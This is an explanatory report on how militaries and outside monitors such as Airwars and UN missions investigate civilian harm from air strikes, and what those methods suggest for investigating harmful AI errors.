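# Investigating Harmful AI Errors: Methods from Military Civilian-Harm Assessment

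## What is a civilian-harm assessment, and why compare it with AI errors?

A civilian-harm assessment is a military's review of whether one of its own operations killed or injured civilians or damaged their property. It usually begins with a report from the unit that fired, a victim's relative, an aid group or a newspaper. American forces carried out many of these assessments during the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Journalists, UN missions and monitoring groups have investigated many of the same strikes and have often reached different death tolls.

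Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence now face a similar task. When an AI system contributes to a death, a wrongful arrest or the loss of a family's income, someone has to find out what happened, and the organisation whose system was involved holds most of the evidence. Militaries have systematically examined their own fatal mistakes for about two decades. They have often done it badly, and those failures are also a reason to study their methods.

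### Civilians, combatants and harm

The basic terms come from the laws of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) lists the rules that bind states through established practice. A combatant is a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, other than medical and religious personnel. A civilian is anyone who is not a member of the armed forces. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. When soldiers fight insurgents who wear no uniform, they often have to guess from a person's behaviour whether that person is protected.

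*Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), the US Department of Defense's standing instruction on the subject, gives a definition of civilian harm whose core is death or physical injury to civilians, and damage to civilian property, as a result of military operations. The department's policy is to consider wider effects as well where it can, such as the loss of essential services. Assessors mostly use the narrower meaning and give priority to deaths and injuries. US commands are supposed to open a review promptly when they learn of possible casualties, while each commander sets the criteria for reviewing damaged buildings. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, still listed the instruction as guidance in June 2026, after cutting the staff and budget for this work.

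Analysts use "collateral damage" to mean harm to civilians who were near a genuine military target, though newspapers tend to use it for any civilian death in war. Misidentification is a different error, in which the attacker mistakes civilians for the enemy and strikes them on purpose. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, describe how US forces in Afghanistan assumed that the civilians they killed were collateral damage, when in about half of the incidents they had misidentified the target. (Both work at CNA, a research organisation that has studied civilian harm for the US military since the Iraq war.) The two errors need different remedies. A more accurate bomb may spare civilians near a real target, but it won't protect people whom the crew has mistaken for fighters. In August 2021 a US strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children,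 after such a mistake, as the law professor Rebecca Crootof recounts in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026).

### What the laws of war require

An attacker has three main duties. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the wording Henckaerts gives. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Lawyers judge whether an attacker met these duties by what the attacker knew or could have expected beforehand, so a strike can kill civilians without being unlawful. The commander may have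 foreseen some deaths that were not excessive, or may have taken every feasible precaution and still been wrong. According to an analysis at the law and policy site Just Security, an investigator therefore has to decide whether the harm was a foreseen and permissible risk, something nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or something somebody should have foreseen and prevented. A violation is likely only in the last case.

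### Four kinds of inquiry

Suppose a drone crew fires at a pickup truck, and the next day a local reporter publishes photographs of a dead family. Several inquiries could follow, and reporters would probably call each of them "the investigation".

In an assessment, staff try to determine whether the harm occurred and whether their own side caused it. They start by matching the report against the record of strikes at that place and time. If no strike fits, they may recommend ending the assessment. Otherwise they judge whether it is "more likely than not" that the operation caused civilian casualties. The Department of Defense justifies this fairly low standard of proof by noting that information in war is usually incomplete, and it tells assessors they can meet the standard without imagery. A positive result is not a finding of fault, since the department holds that civilian harm does not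 in itself indicate a violation of the law of war, a crime or other misconduct. The department also prefers officials to speak publicly of "reports" and "results" rather than "allegations" and "findings", though most other writers still call an unassessed claim an allegation.

An administrative investigation looks more deeply than an assessment into how the harm came about. A commander can order one when an assessment leaves questions open, when there may have been misconduct short of a crime, or when the event is complex or serious enough to need it. In the US Army, Regulation 15-6 governs the procedure. In the truck case, the investigating officer would want to know what the crew saw, what intelligence they had, who approved the shot, and why they all thought the passengers were fighters. Assessments and investigations overlap, since the department wants assessors to record causes and lessons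 too.

A criminal investigation determines whether a particular person broke the law. If assessors find credible information that a crime caused the harm, they must suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify military criminal investigators. This is uncommon. According to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, the US military conducted thousands of assessments and administrative investigations over eighteen years of war, many of them into deaths that may have involved no violation. The article contrasts them with the case of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, whom the army prosecuted for murdering Afghan civilians in 2012. Crootof thinks nobody should be criminally liable for a wartime act unless somebody acted wilfully, but she points out that this leaves victims of accidents without a remedy in international or domestic law.

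Finally, analysts can examine hundreds of cases together to see what recurs, which is called a lessons-learned study. Lewis and Ilachinski say CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents in this way. One of their examples describes a pattern that no investigator of a single strike could have seen. In 2009 the commander in Afghanistan told his forces to limit air strikes on residential compounds and other places where civilians were likely to be. Analysts reviewing the incidents that followed noticed that crews had become more careful about buildings, but several strikes still hit groups of people in the open. Commanders then clarified the guidance, and civilian casualties from air strikes fell. Lewis and Ilachinski are describing the results of their own organisation's advice, so some caution is in order.

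Of these inquiries, the criminal one tends to get the most attention. Simmons (2022) argues that this is a mistake in *Investigations into Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, a paper for the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict. States must investigate possible war crimes, but she thinks they also have good reason to examine lawful harm, because a narrow search for a guilty individual misses bad planning and systemic faults that will cause more deaths.

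In all of this work, a military examines its own conduct. Outsiders keep their own records. In *“Casualty recording” and “civilian harm tracking”*, Every Casualty Counts distinguishes casualty recording, which anyone can do, from civilian harm tracking, which an armed force does internally. Casualty recording aims for a complete and open account of every individual killed or injured.

### What counts as an AI incident

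An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines the term broadly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so. Legal definitions vary, and some schemes also count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

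The word "indirectly" covers many cases, including incidents in which the system worked exactly as its designers intended. It therefore helps to separate three ways AI can be involved. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag likely fraud, and a family that has done nothing wrong loses its income.

- The output was wrong. The model matched the parents to another household's bank records.
- People relied on the output wrongly. The model produced a weak lead for a caseworker to check, and the caseworker treated it as a verdict. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is a common reason.
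- The system sped up a process that was already faulty. The office's records had been out of date for years and now and then an innocent family suffered for it. With the model the office could handle a year's cases in a week, and the mistakes grew with the caseload.

A better model would fix only the first of these. Crootof finds all three in military targeting. Unsuitable data can cause a target-selection system to produce a wrong target. Operators defer to the system even when their whole job is to check it, so she does not accept that keeping a human in the loop solves the problem. The system's speed also multiplies old human errors, such as reading ambiguous signs as proof of what one already believes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that automation may reduce human error while introducing new kinds of mistakes.

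In a real case it can be hard to tell which of the three happened, or whether AI mattered at all. The US strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, according to Lawfare. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) lists the strike as an AI incident, based on a news article and a machine-written summary, but in April 2026 Crootof treated AI's part in it as still unconfirmed.

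### The case for the comparison

The strongest similarity is that the organization involved in the harm holds most of the evidence. After an air strike, the military has the video, the intelligence and the record of who approved what. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), someone investigating an AI error needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Developers and deployers have nearly all of this, so the paper recommends that they retain it and make it available to investigators.

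The people who were harmed are not part of the inquiry, but they know different things from the investigators. In March 2017, US forces bombed a school near Raqqa, Syria, that they believed the Islamic State was using. The military had no video evidence of civilian deaths and declared the reports of them not credible. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) uses the episode to illustrate how little the military can learn from aircraft about strikes on buildings. Anyone who knew who had been inside the school was on the ground. A patient or benefits claimant harmed by an AI error may be in an even worse position, because they may never learn that software played a part in the decision.

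In both settings, harm has a mix of causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* traces incidents to the design of the system, the circumstances of its use and the mental demands of the task. Just Security's legal analysis of military AI similarly suggests that harm involving AI may come less often from one person's misconduct than from poor training, inadequate testing or too much trust in certain data, with responsibility spread over programmers, engineers and commanders. An inquiry that looks for one culprit or one bug is likely to miss most of these causes.

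Militaries and companies also have reasons not to admit errors. Lewis and Ilachinski recall that international forces in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in late 2008 to rebut outside allegations, and only later found the data useful for preventing deaths. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a law article based on the US military's own assessments, concludes that mistakes in the American counterterrorism campaign were far more common than generally acknowledged, and that some were predictable and avoidable. Companies that admit errors risk lawsuits and lost customers. Crootof observes that military contractors have every incentive not to play down what their technology can do, and there is little reason to expect more candour from firms that sell to hospitals or banks.

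AI researchers usually take aviation as their model for investigating errors, with good reason. But *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the public databases of AI incidents, which were inspired by aviation, have no comparable specialist investigators. For now, the organisation responsible for an AI error often investigates itself, or outsiders try to investigate without access, which is much closer to what happens after an air strike than after a plane crash.

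The analogy still needs testing. One obvious objection is that armies use lethal force deliberately and may lawfully accept some civilian deaths, an allowance nobody extends to a hospital's software. No author seems to have made the full comparison, though several have come close. In 2018 CNA complained that diplomats were debating the risks of autonomous weapons in largely theoretical terms, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine how lessons from conventional warfare would apply. Lewis and Ilachinski then used the record of civilian harm to identify tasks where AI might prevent it, such as spotting people who wander into the target area. Devitt's *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) uses their classification of incidents to study moral responsibility when people and AI systems fight as a team. The Just Security analysis considers how AI will affect investigations in war. Crootof wants militaries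 to learn from studies of civilian harm and from high-risk industries that have combined people and machines for longer. All of this work concerns military uses of AI, and none of it applies the comparison to a benefits office or a hospital.

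## What does a military do when told that it has killed civilians?

The reporter who photographed the family killed in the pickup truck can send her pictures to the US military and ask what happened. Since December 2023, the Department of Defense has had one written procedure for handling such reports. Before that, the steps varied between regional headquarters. At each stage, it matters who does the work and how closely that person is connected to the crew that fired.

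### From a report to a result

Anyone can report civilian casualties. US units and the staff who check what a strike has hit must report any sign of them as soon as practicable. The department also accepts information from allies, aid organisations, journalists, social media and local people. Each combatant command, the headquarters that runs US operations in a region, must give the public ways to submit these reports, including one on the internet.

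The report should reach a civilian harm assessment cell, a team that normally sits at the command's headquarters. Its members are supposed to have expertise in intelligence, weapons use and judging the effects of a strike, and some should know the region and its language. They work for the command whose forces may have caused the harm, though not for the crew's own unit. They first check whether they have a date, a time and a specific location, some indication of death, injury or damage, and some reason to think US forces were responsible. If the reporter left out the time of the strike, the cell should ask her for it where practicable. The command gives each incident it publishes a tracking number, so she can in principle follow her case through the quarterly lists on its website. Commanders may leave incidents off those lists to protect secrets or confidential sources, or to avoid spreading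 disinformation.

Staff then conduct an initial review, looking for other reports of the same event and checking the strike records. The department tells them to search an area and time span wide enough to include every operation that might match, presumably because witnesses get dates and place names wrong. The cell can do the review itself, or the commander can assign it to a subordinate or supporting command. No unit or individual directly involved in the event may take part. If the reviewers find no matching strike, the commander or a designated official has to agree before they stop.

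If something does fit, the cell or another unit carries out the assessment, again excluding anyone who was directly involved. Assessors should consider all reasonably available information, including what outsiders have supplied, before deciding whether US forces "more likely than not" caused the harm. The department's explanation of that phrase favours the reporter more than one might expect. If there is reason to believe that a US operation killed civilians, assessors should accept that it did unless the other information gives greater reason to believe that it did not. In the truck case, photographs of the dead and a matching strike would probably be enough unless the military had better evidence to the contrary, and drone footage in which no children happen to be visible isn't obviously better.

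For an accepted report, the assessors should give separate figures for dead and injured, with a range if they are unsure, and explain how the harm came about. The commander or a designated official then approves the result, sends it back, gives the case to another unit or orders an investigation. So the crew's squadron can't clear itself, but the officer who signs off may be accountable for the whole operation. Simmons argues that when a violation of the law is possible, keeping implicated people out of the inquiry is only the minimum, and that militaries also need independent oversight of how they investigate. The American assessment procedure meets that minimum, but no step requires approval from outside the command.

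The command can respond to the family at any point, without waiting for a result. The commander decides whether to acknowledge the deaths, express condolences or offer practical help such as medical care. The department states that its procedure gives nobody a right they could enforce in court, so the reporter can't use the instruction to force the cell to answer her.

The command must reopen a closed assessment or start an investigation if new information could change the result, or if something else casts serious doubt on it. New information had already led the military to reverse a finding under earlier rules, about the school near Raqqa that US forces bombed in March 2017. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission interviewed local people, including relatives of the dead, and learned that civilians had been living in the building. Human Rights Watch took this to the military, which then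 accepted that the strike had killed civilians.

### What a full investigation can find

The commander largely decides whether to go further, unless there may have been a war crime. The department leaves it to the armed services to regulate how investigations are conducted, and the most widely used regulation is Army Regulation 15-6. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) follows one case through that process. On a June morning in 2008, Naiz Mohamed and his son were digging beside a road in eastern Afghanistan. A US company commander thought they were planting a bomb and authorised warning shots. They kept digging. Two minutes later the commander ordered his squad to shoot, and a rifle round killed the father.

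The squad searched the site, realised that the pair had been working on an irrigation ditch, and reported the mistake. No journalist, aid group or politician had asked about the death, but the task force commander appointed an investigating officer the next day, with instructions to interview people from the dead man's family and community. The inquiry took 40 days and produced more than 92 pages. The officer found that four soldiers with different scopes had been unable to see the trench from their post, and that the spot, about 25 metres from the road, was an unlikely place for a bomb aimed at vehicles. A senior commander who reviewed the findings noted that an enemy would not be expected to ignore warning shots. He concluded that the company commander could have moved his men to get a better look without unacceptable risk.

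An assessment might have recorded only that rifle fire killed one civilian. The investigation explained how several soldiers came to share a mistaken belief and why their test of that belief was poor, but it occupied an officer for more than a month. Investigating officers often have no other duty until they finish, and during the air war against the Islamic State the military was receiving far more reports than it could investigate this way. In 2014 it introduced a short form, the civilian casualty credibility assessment report, which staff could open without waiting for a commander's order. Mahanty thinks this made it less likely that a report would go entirely unexamined. He also thinks much was lost, because an investigating officer meets the people who were harmed and looks for lessons, while someone filling in a form at headquarters usually does neither.

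Because commanders have discretion, sometimes nobody has investigated at all. Ramming Chappell (2024), a critique of the American system, begins with a strike in Syria. Aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd, then two larger bombs on the survivors. An initial military assessment put the dead at about seventy, most of them women and children. An Air Force lawyer flagged the strike as a possible war crime, which should have led to an investigation, but nobody investigated at the time, and coalition forces bulldozed the site.

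### How often investigators visited the scene

Mahanty's case comes from a larger study of the same name, *In Search of Answers*, which his organisation, the Center for Civilians in Conflict, produced with the Human Rights Institute at Columbia Law School. The researchers analysed 228 reports of US military investigations into possible civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. US Central Command had released the reports, and officers had conducted most of the inquiries under Regulation 15-6. The researchers also interviewed serving and former officers, government officials and human rights workers, and held workshops with service members.

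Investigators regularly interviewed soldiers, but they interviewed civilian witnesses in only 21.5 percent of the cases and visited the site in 16 percent. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* adds that investigators rarely explained why they had not interviewed civilians or visited the site, and that commanders and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway. Distance and danger explain some of these omissions, and witnesses can face retaliation if their neighbours see them talking to American troops. A few investigators met witnesses somewhere else or asked local partners to photograph the damage. But interviews with civilians were rare even where the military had plenty of troops to arrange them.

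These percentages cover only cases that a commander thought worth investigating and that Central Command later released, so they aren't rates for all reported incidents, many of which were never investigated. An investigation can also reach the right answer without a site visit. Mahanty reports that in 78 percent of the Afghan investigations, the military accepted, without a visit or an interview, that it had caused harm. Soldiers on the ground had often seen the result. That proportion fell sharply in the later air campaigns, when reports increasingly came from outside the military, which relied even more on its own records to check them.

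A site visit changed the result of the investigation into a US airstrike in Mosul in March 2017. A US aircraft dropped a single guided bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had stored inside, and the building collapsed on more than a hundred civilians. US and Iraqi forces had been watching the building closely, but neither knew that families were sheltering there. Twelve investigators spent several weeks on the case. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020), they had to visit the site to find the bodies on the lower floors and talk to relatives to identify the dead.

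Reports from within the ranks were the other main source of cases. They prompted 60.5 percent of the investigations that the researchers studied from the period up to 2014, including the one into Mohamed's death. Mahanty considers this self-reporting a strength, but not one to rely on. In a 2013 survey of US troops in Iraq, 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines said they would report a comrade who had hurt or killed a civilian. In some files, the investigating officer suspected that someone had falsified the first report to hide possible harm.

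### What RAND and CNA found

In its defence act for 2020, Congress ordered an independent assessment of the whole system. RAND and CNA carried it out, and *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022) presents the results. The researchers interviewed more than 80 officials, military personnel and aid workers. They also collected over 3,000 assessments, investigation files and strike records, many of them not public, and examined a random sample. The Pentagon sponsored the work and reviewed it for security before release, so its criticism would be hard to dismiss as the work of activists.

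Their most important finding is that assessors often demanded more than the official standard of proof when the target was a building. Defense officials described that standard, "more likely than not," as a 51 percent probability, but assessors often wanted positive proof from the military's own sources. If someone reported deaths in a building that US forces had certainly hit, and the video showed no civilians, assessors tended to declare the report not credible. An overhead camera can't see through a collapsed roof, so such a video is very weak evidence that no civilians were killed. McNerney and colleagues found several cases in which the military rejected a report, then discovered more of its own footage showing civilian casualties and reversed itself. They conclude that assessors were systematically undercounting in some kinds of case. A company could make the same mistake with an AI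 system if it searched its logs for an error, found none and told the person who complained that nothing had gone wrong.

McNerney and colleagues cite a study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which assessments from aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. The sample is small, but figures from the war against the Islamic State suggest a similar problem. US military sources helped to identify all but 23 of the 191 incidents that the military accepted, yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the casualties it identified between 2015 and 2017. This is because the military is good at noticing a few people killed in the open or in a vehicle, but much worse at noticing deaths inside buildings, where a single strike tends to kill more people.

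The department's 2023 explanation of the standard looks like a reply to this criticism. Problems with the records would be harder to fix by rewriting an instruction. Crews or their headquarters sometimes typed strikes into a log by hand and made mistakes. Assessors weren't always sure which unit to ask, since the one that authorised a strike might have worse data than the one that flew it. Some couldn't open the classified network that stored the official damage assessments. According to RAND, each command kept its own spreadsheets, and one officer knew from experience that data was missing but couldn't say how much. When the military replaced the software that held its strike videos, an official had to fly to another country to retrieve the old database. McNerney told Army Times (2022) that his team called the data management "a hot mess" and that even the defense secretary's office had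 trouble getting information.

The gaps were worst for unplanned strikes. A strike to rescue troops under fire may leave neither the intelligence file nor the estimate of likely damage that a deliberate attack does, and assessors in Iraq and Syria often had the most trouble finding video of these strikes. Staff also moved on after a few months, while reports of deaths often arrived long after the event. One official recalled that after an intense series of strikes in Iraq, ten people worked full time to put three days of bombing in order, so that it "would play out like a movie". Without that work, even those who had run the strikes could not say exactly what had happened. The Iraqi case supports Simmons's outline of an investigative system, which starts with recording operations before any report of harm comes in. The department had planned to replace the spreadsheets with a central database,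 but stopped work on it in 2025.

Full investigations contained more detail, but the military learned less from them than it could have. Officers recorded such different information that analysts struggled to compare cases. Lawyers kept the files, so a team studying civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2009 had to approach each command's legal staff in turn, and some lawyers warned the team about sharing what it received. Even the troops involved in an incident usually didn't see the results. Investigators also tended to examine each case in isolation. After a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, they produced a detailed account but didn't look at earlier incidents, so they missed that many of the causes were old problems.

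Many service members also found the word "investigation" threatening, with some reason, since several reports meant to draw lessons also recommended disciplining the people involved. McNerney and colleagues proposed a separate, standard report on every incident, purely for learning, which would take less work than an investigation and record more than an assessment. It is unclear whether soldiers would be more candid in this report, since it would still describe who did what.

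### When the report has nowhere to go

All of this assumes that the military receives the report. On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela to capture its president, Nicolás Maduro. Airwars, a monitoring group based in Britain, gathered information on civilian casualties and tried to submit it to US Southern Command, which is responsible for operations in Latin America. The Intercept (2026) reported that the group soon learned the command had no mechanism for receiving it. The equivalent commands for the Middle East and Africa had one, according to Airwars' *U.S. Military Command That Attacked Venezuela Gutted Its Civilian Harm Team*.

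The Pentagon told Airwars to use the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence instead. The department had created this central office to advise commands and spread lessons among them. By then, its staff had fallen from 40 to nine within a year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), and current officials said the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents.

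Years earlier, McNerney and colleagues had noted in a footnote that Southern Command had neither dedicated staff nor a standing cell for civilian casualties, because nobody expected a war in its region. The 2023 instruction was supposed to fix this by requiring commands to set up their cells and public channels in preparation for a conflict. In March 2026 the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) released a letter to the head of Southern Command with questions about his procedures and staffing. The letter cites media reports of at least seven civilians killed or injured in the January operation. U.S. Southern Command now has a web page where people can submit reports, which at least formally closes the gap.

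The command had no one whose job was to receive the Venezuelan reports, and nobody had judged them unreliable. Counting accepted and rejected reports would not have revealed this problem. An AI company that counts only the complaints that reach its safety team could miss the same problem.

### Israel and Britain

Israel begins with a narrower question, which is whether its soldiers may have committed a crime. Since 2014 its army has had a fact-finding mechanism under the General Staff to examine what the army calls exceptional incidents. Teams of officers collect the facts and pass them to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. In defence of this arrangement, the army points out that the officers come from outside the chain of command they are examining. But the Advocate General also advises commanders on what they may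 lawfully attack, and Israeli human rights groups have long criticised this dual role. Because the mechanism exists to inform a decision about possible crimes, it is less suited to telling a family whether the army killed their relatives in a lawful strike or by an honest mistake, which the American assessment, whatever its faults, does try to establish.

Britain has had to investigate some of the same events several times. *New report calls for fresh approach to UK investigations of civilian harm*, by the civilian rights group Ceasefire, blames weak early forensic work, poor records, reluctant witnesses and a closing of ranks. Its main example is the alleged killing of Afghans by British special forces. The government set up a public inquiry more than ten years after the events, following numerous internal investigations that Ceasefire considers flawed. An inquiry that starts so late has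 to rely on the evidence earlier investigators collected.

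## How do outside monitors establish who was killed?

In recent wars, outside monitors have preserved much of the evidence that a late inquiry would need. Airwars, the group that tried to report the casualties in Venezuela, has recorded civilian deaths from air strikes and shelling since 2014. By mid-2026, its *Civilian Casualty Archive* listed 14,130 incidents, more than half of them in Syria. Its researchers do not see strike logs or drone video, and work mostly from what local people publish online. Other monitors interview witnesses, examine bomb fragments or estimate how many deaths went unrecorded.

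### From a Facebook post to a record

Suppose the drone crew fired at the pickup truck in Syria. Airwars researchers read local-language news and social media every day, according to Airwars' *Casualty Recording*, so one of them might find the reporter's photographs, a post on a village Facebook page and a video of the funeral. The researcher would save a copy of each. Airwars doesn't exclude sources because of their politics, and even uses militant propaganda that bears directly on an event, but labels it as propaganda.

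The researcher then has to work out whether the three sources describe the same strike. Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) explains that researchers start from one claim with a particular date and place, search for everything else that refers to it, and link the sources under a single event code. Airwars could still count the family twice if the Facebook post gives the date of the funeral instead of the strike. It could also leave a family out of the count if two strikes hit the same road that morning and researchers record them as one.

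Monitors define a single strike differently, which makes their totals hard to compare. In Yemen, the investigative group Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN) treated all munitions that landed within 1,500 metres and 60 minutes of each other as one air strike. Their *Yemen Methodology & Collection Protocol* describes the time limit as arbitrary. The Yemen Data Project instead counts "air raids", which include every strike on one location within about an hour. The raids it counted in the first four years of the air campaign included at least 19,511 individual strikes and perhaps as many as 45,563.

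Next, Airwars staff try to find the place. Airwars' *Methodology* requires an "exact location" to be supported by images of a strike there, which staff match to satellite pictures. If a report only names a school, Airwars would list the school as a nearby landmark, even if it is easy to find on a map, because the bomb may have landed beside it. With less information, Airwars gives a street, a village or a district. Military assessors often begin with a report from a group like Airwars, and a precise location helps them match the case with a strike. *Tracking Civilian Harm from the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, 2025) notes that third parties prompted more than 70 percent of the US-led coalition's investigations into civilian harm in the war against the Islamic State.

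Airwars rates the evidence about who fired separately from the evidence of harm. It calls a strike "declared" if an official has accepted responsibility for it, and "likely" if at least two sources attribute it to the same belligerent. If the sources disagree, the strike is "contested", and if only one source names an attacker, it is a "single source claim". These ratings depend on how many sources agree, so a strike may be rated "likely" because villagers who saw only an explosion are all repeating the same guess.

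Airwars records a minimum and a maximum number of casualties. If a reporter counted five dead and a Facebook page counted six, Airwars would record 5–6. If a source revises its figure, Airwars uses the latest one. When sources don't make clear whether a dead person was a civilian or a fighter, Airwars leaves that person out of both the civilian and the fighter minimum. For example, in June 2025 a strike hit a vehicle carrying three men near the Iran–Iraq border, and Airwars recorded 2–3 fighters and 0–1 civilians killed.

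A second team at Airwars writes the account, sets the ranges and grades the incident, and its work goes through at least three rounds of review before publication. Until then, trusted organisations can look at the sources, but Airwars does not give them a reviewed death toll or name an attacker. It treats published records as provisional and updates them when new sources appear.

### What each grade requires

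| Grade | What Airwars requires | Incidents in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A belligerent has accepted responsibility for the deaths or injuries | 423 |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and a belligerent was probably or certainly active nearby that day | 6,420 |
| Weak | Only one source reports the harm, though often with names or images, and there were confirmed strikes nearby | 1,662 |
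| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible, or about whether civilians came to harm | 4,203 |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, another party was probably responsible, or there was probably no civilian harm | 281 |

Airwars grades a case as "confirmed" only if the attacker admits the harm, however good the other evidence is. If the truck family's relatives had death certificates and ten witnesses, but the air force denied everything, the case could not rise above "fair". Bellingcat and GLAN, by contrast, can confirm an air strike in Yemen with three sources and several methods of verification, whether or not the Saudi-led coalition accepts responsibility. A count of confirmed cases in the Airwars archive would therefore include only those the attacker had admitted, about 3 percent of its incidents. Admissions can also come late. In August 2026, Airwars' *The U.S. accepts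 killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reported on official acceptance of deaths in Yemen from the year before.

An incident can be labeled "contested" because nobody is sure that civilians died, or because everyone agrees that a family died but some sources blame Russian aircraft and others blame the coalition. A researcher who left out all 4,203 contested incidents to be cautious would probably discard many well-documented deaths.

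### Changes for Gaza and Iran

In Gaza, local sources rarely named Israel as the attacker because they assumed their readers knew. Airwars therefore adjusted its grades to count a credible incident as "fair" if a single source names a belligerent (*Methodology note*, 2023). Its separate attribution rating stays at "single source claim" so that readers can see how little explicit evidence there is. Airwars also matches the victims' names it finds with the lists published by the Palestinian Ministry of Health.

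For Gaza, Airwars assumes that a dead person was a civilian unless a source indicates otherwise, which will raise the civilian toll if local sources don't mention that someone was a fighter. But it doesn't add people buried under rubble until a source says they are dead, which lowers the toll, at least for a while.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, two air forces were bombing the same country, often with the same types of munition, and neither systematically reported which strikes were its own. Internet connectivity in Iran fell to about 1 percent of its normal level. *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), a brief by Airwars, the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA), which has a network of contacts inside the country, explains that Airwars therefore began with a chronological database of events,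 as a basis for further research when more information emerged. By June, according to Airwars' *Research*, the group had tracked about 1,000 incidents in 14 countries.

Some attacks happen at sea, where there are few witnesses and no buildings to match with satellite pictures. Airwars' *Tracking and researching attacks at sea in the US, Israel, Iran war* (2026) describes how researchers used the position signals that ships broadcast, which are accurate to about ten metres unless someone interferes with them. They also searched local media in the crews' home countries for names. Airwars counted a missing seafarer as dead if nobody reported a rescue within 96 hours. It waits much longer before presuming that people under rubble in Gaza are dead.

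When no source named the attacker in an incident at sea, Airwars listed Iran, Israel and the United States as possible belligerents and still graded the incident "fair". In Gaza, a "fair" grade requires one source that names the attacker. Both rules make sense for the conditions, but comparisons of the share of "fair" incidents in different wars will partly reflect the difference in rules.

### Witnesses and the UN's standard of proof

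UN fact-finding missions rely much more on interviews. Investigators talk to survivors, relatives and doctors, usually in private, and compare their accounts with documents and images. Most missions accept a claim when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" it, meaning enough reliable and consistent information to persuade an ordinarily prudent person. This is far below the standard for a criminal conviction, and many lawyers also place it slightly below the "more likely than not" standard that the American assessors use. The UN human rights office uses the "reasonable grounds" standard for individual deaths in Ukraine, and warns that the real toll is higher than the number it has verified.

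An interviewer can ask who was in the building, whether fighters had used it and whether anyone received a warning, while someone reading a Facebook post can't ask follow-up questions. Missions also judge whether an attack was lawful, which Airwars leaves to others. In September 2026, a UN mission found that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes in Iran, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). One strike hit the school in Minab, and the other scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, where 22 people died.

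Interviews take time, so a mission can examine only a small share of the incidents in a war like this one. Governments often refuse to let investigators in, so investigators can then only interview people by telephone or speak to refugees. Witnesses may also be afraid to talk. Those in Iran had good reason to be afraid, since HRA had documented at least 1,830 arbitrary arrests by the war's third week.

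### Fragments, craters and satellite images

Physical evidence can show what kind of weapon hit a place. Markings on a fragment may identify the model, the size of a crater gives some idea of the explosive force, and satellite images from before and after the strike narrow down the date. A site visit can also uncover bodies under rubble, as it did in Mosul. Karlshoej-Pedersen notes, however, that such evidence often emerges days or weeks after a strike, when the military has already finished its damage assessment. She praises a recent Dutch military inquiry in Iraq that included a site visit and interviews with survivors.

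Bellingcat and GLAN did as much of their investigation as they could remotely. Their investigators used shadows in photographs to check the time of a strike, measured craters on satellite images and asked weapons experts to identify munitions. They also had to look for anything that might make the strike legitimate, such as a nearby checkpoint or base. A separate organisation, Yemeni Archive, preserved the material, so the people who analysed the evidence didn't also control the stored copies.

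How much a weapon reveals about the attacker depends on who else has it. In Yemen, only the Saudi-led coalition and its allies had military aircraft, so proof of an air strike nearly proved who was responsible. In Iran, a fragment from a bomb used by both the United States and Israeli air forces would leave two suspects. Amnesty International (2026) examined three strikes in Tehran using satellite images, video and testimony, and concluded that the likely targets were two police stations and a base of the Basij militia. At least 25 civilians died in the strikes on the police stations. Neither the United States nor Israel confirmed carrying out any of the three strikes.

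Fragments and craters are poor evidence of how many people died. Bellingcat and GLAN advised their investigators not to count casualties, because reports conflict and images seldom show who was a civilian. They would give a specific number only when they had direct evidence such as death certificates, hospital papers or photographs of gravestones, which they could check against other images. Otherwise they noted the lowest and highest reported tolls without choosing between them.

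### Estimating the deaths nobody recorded

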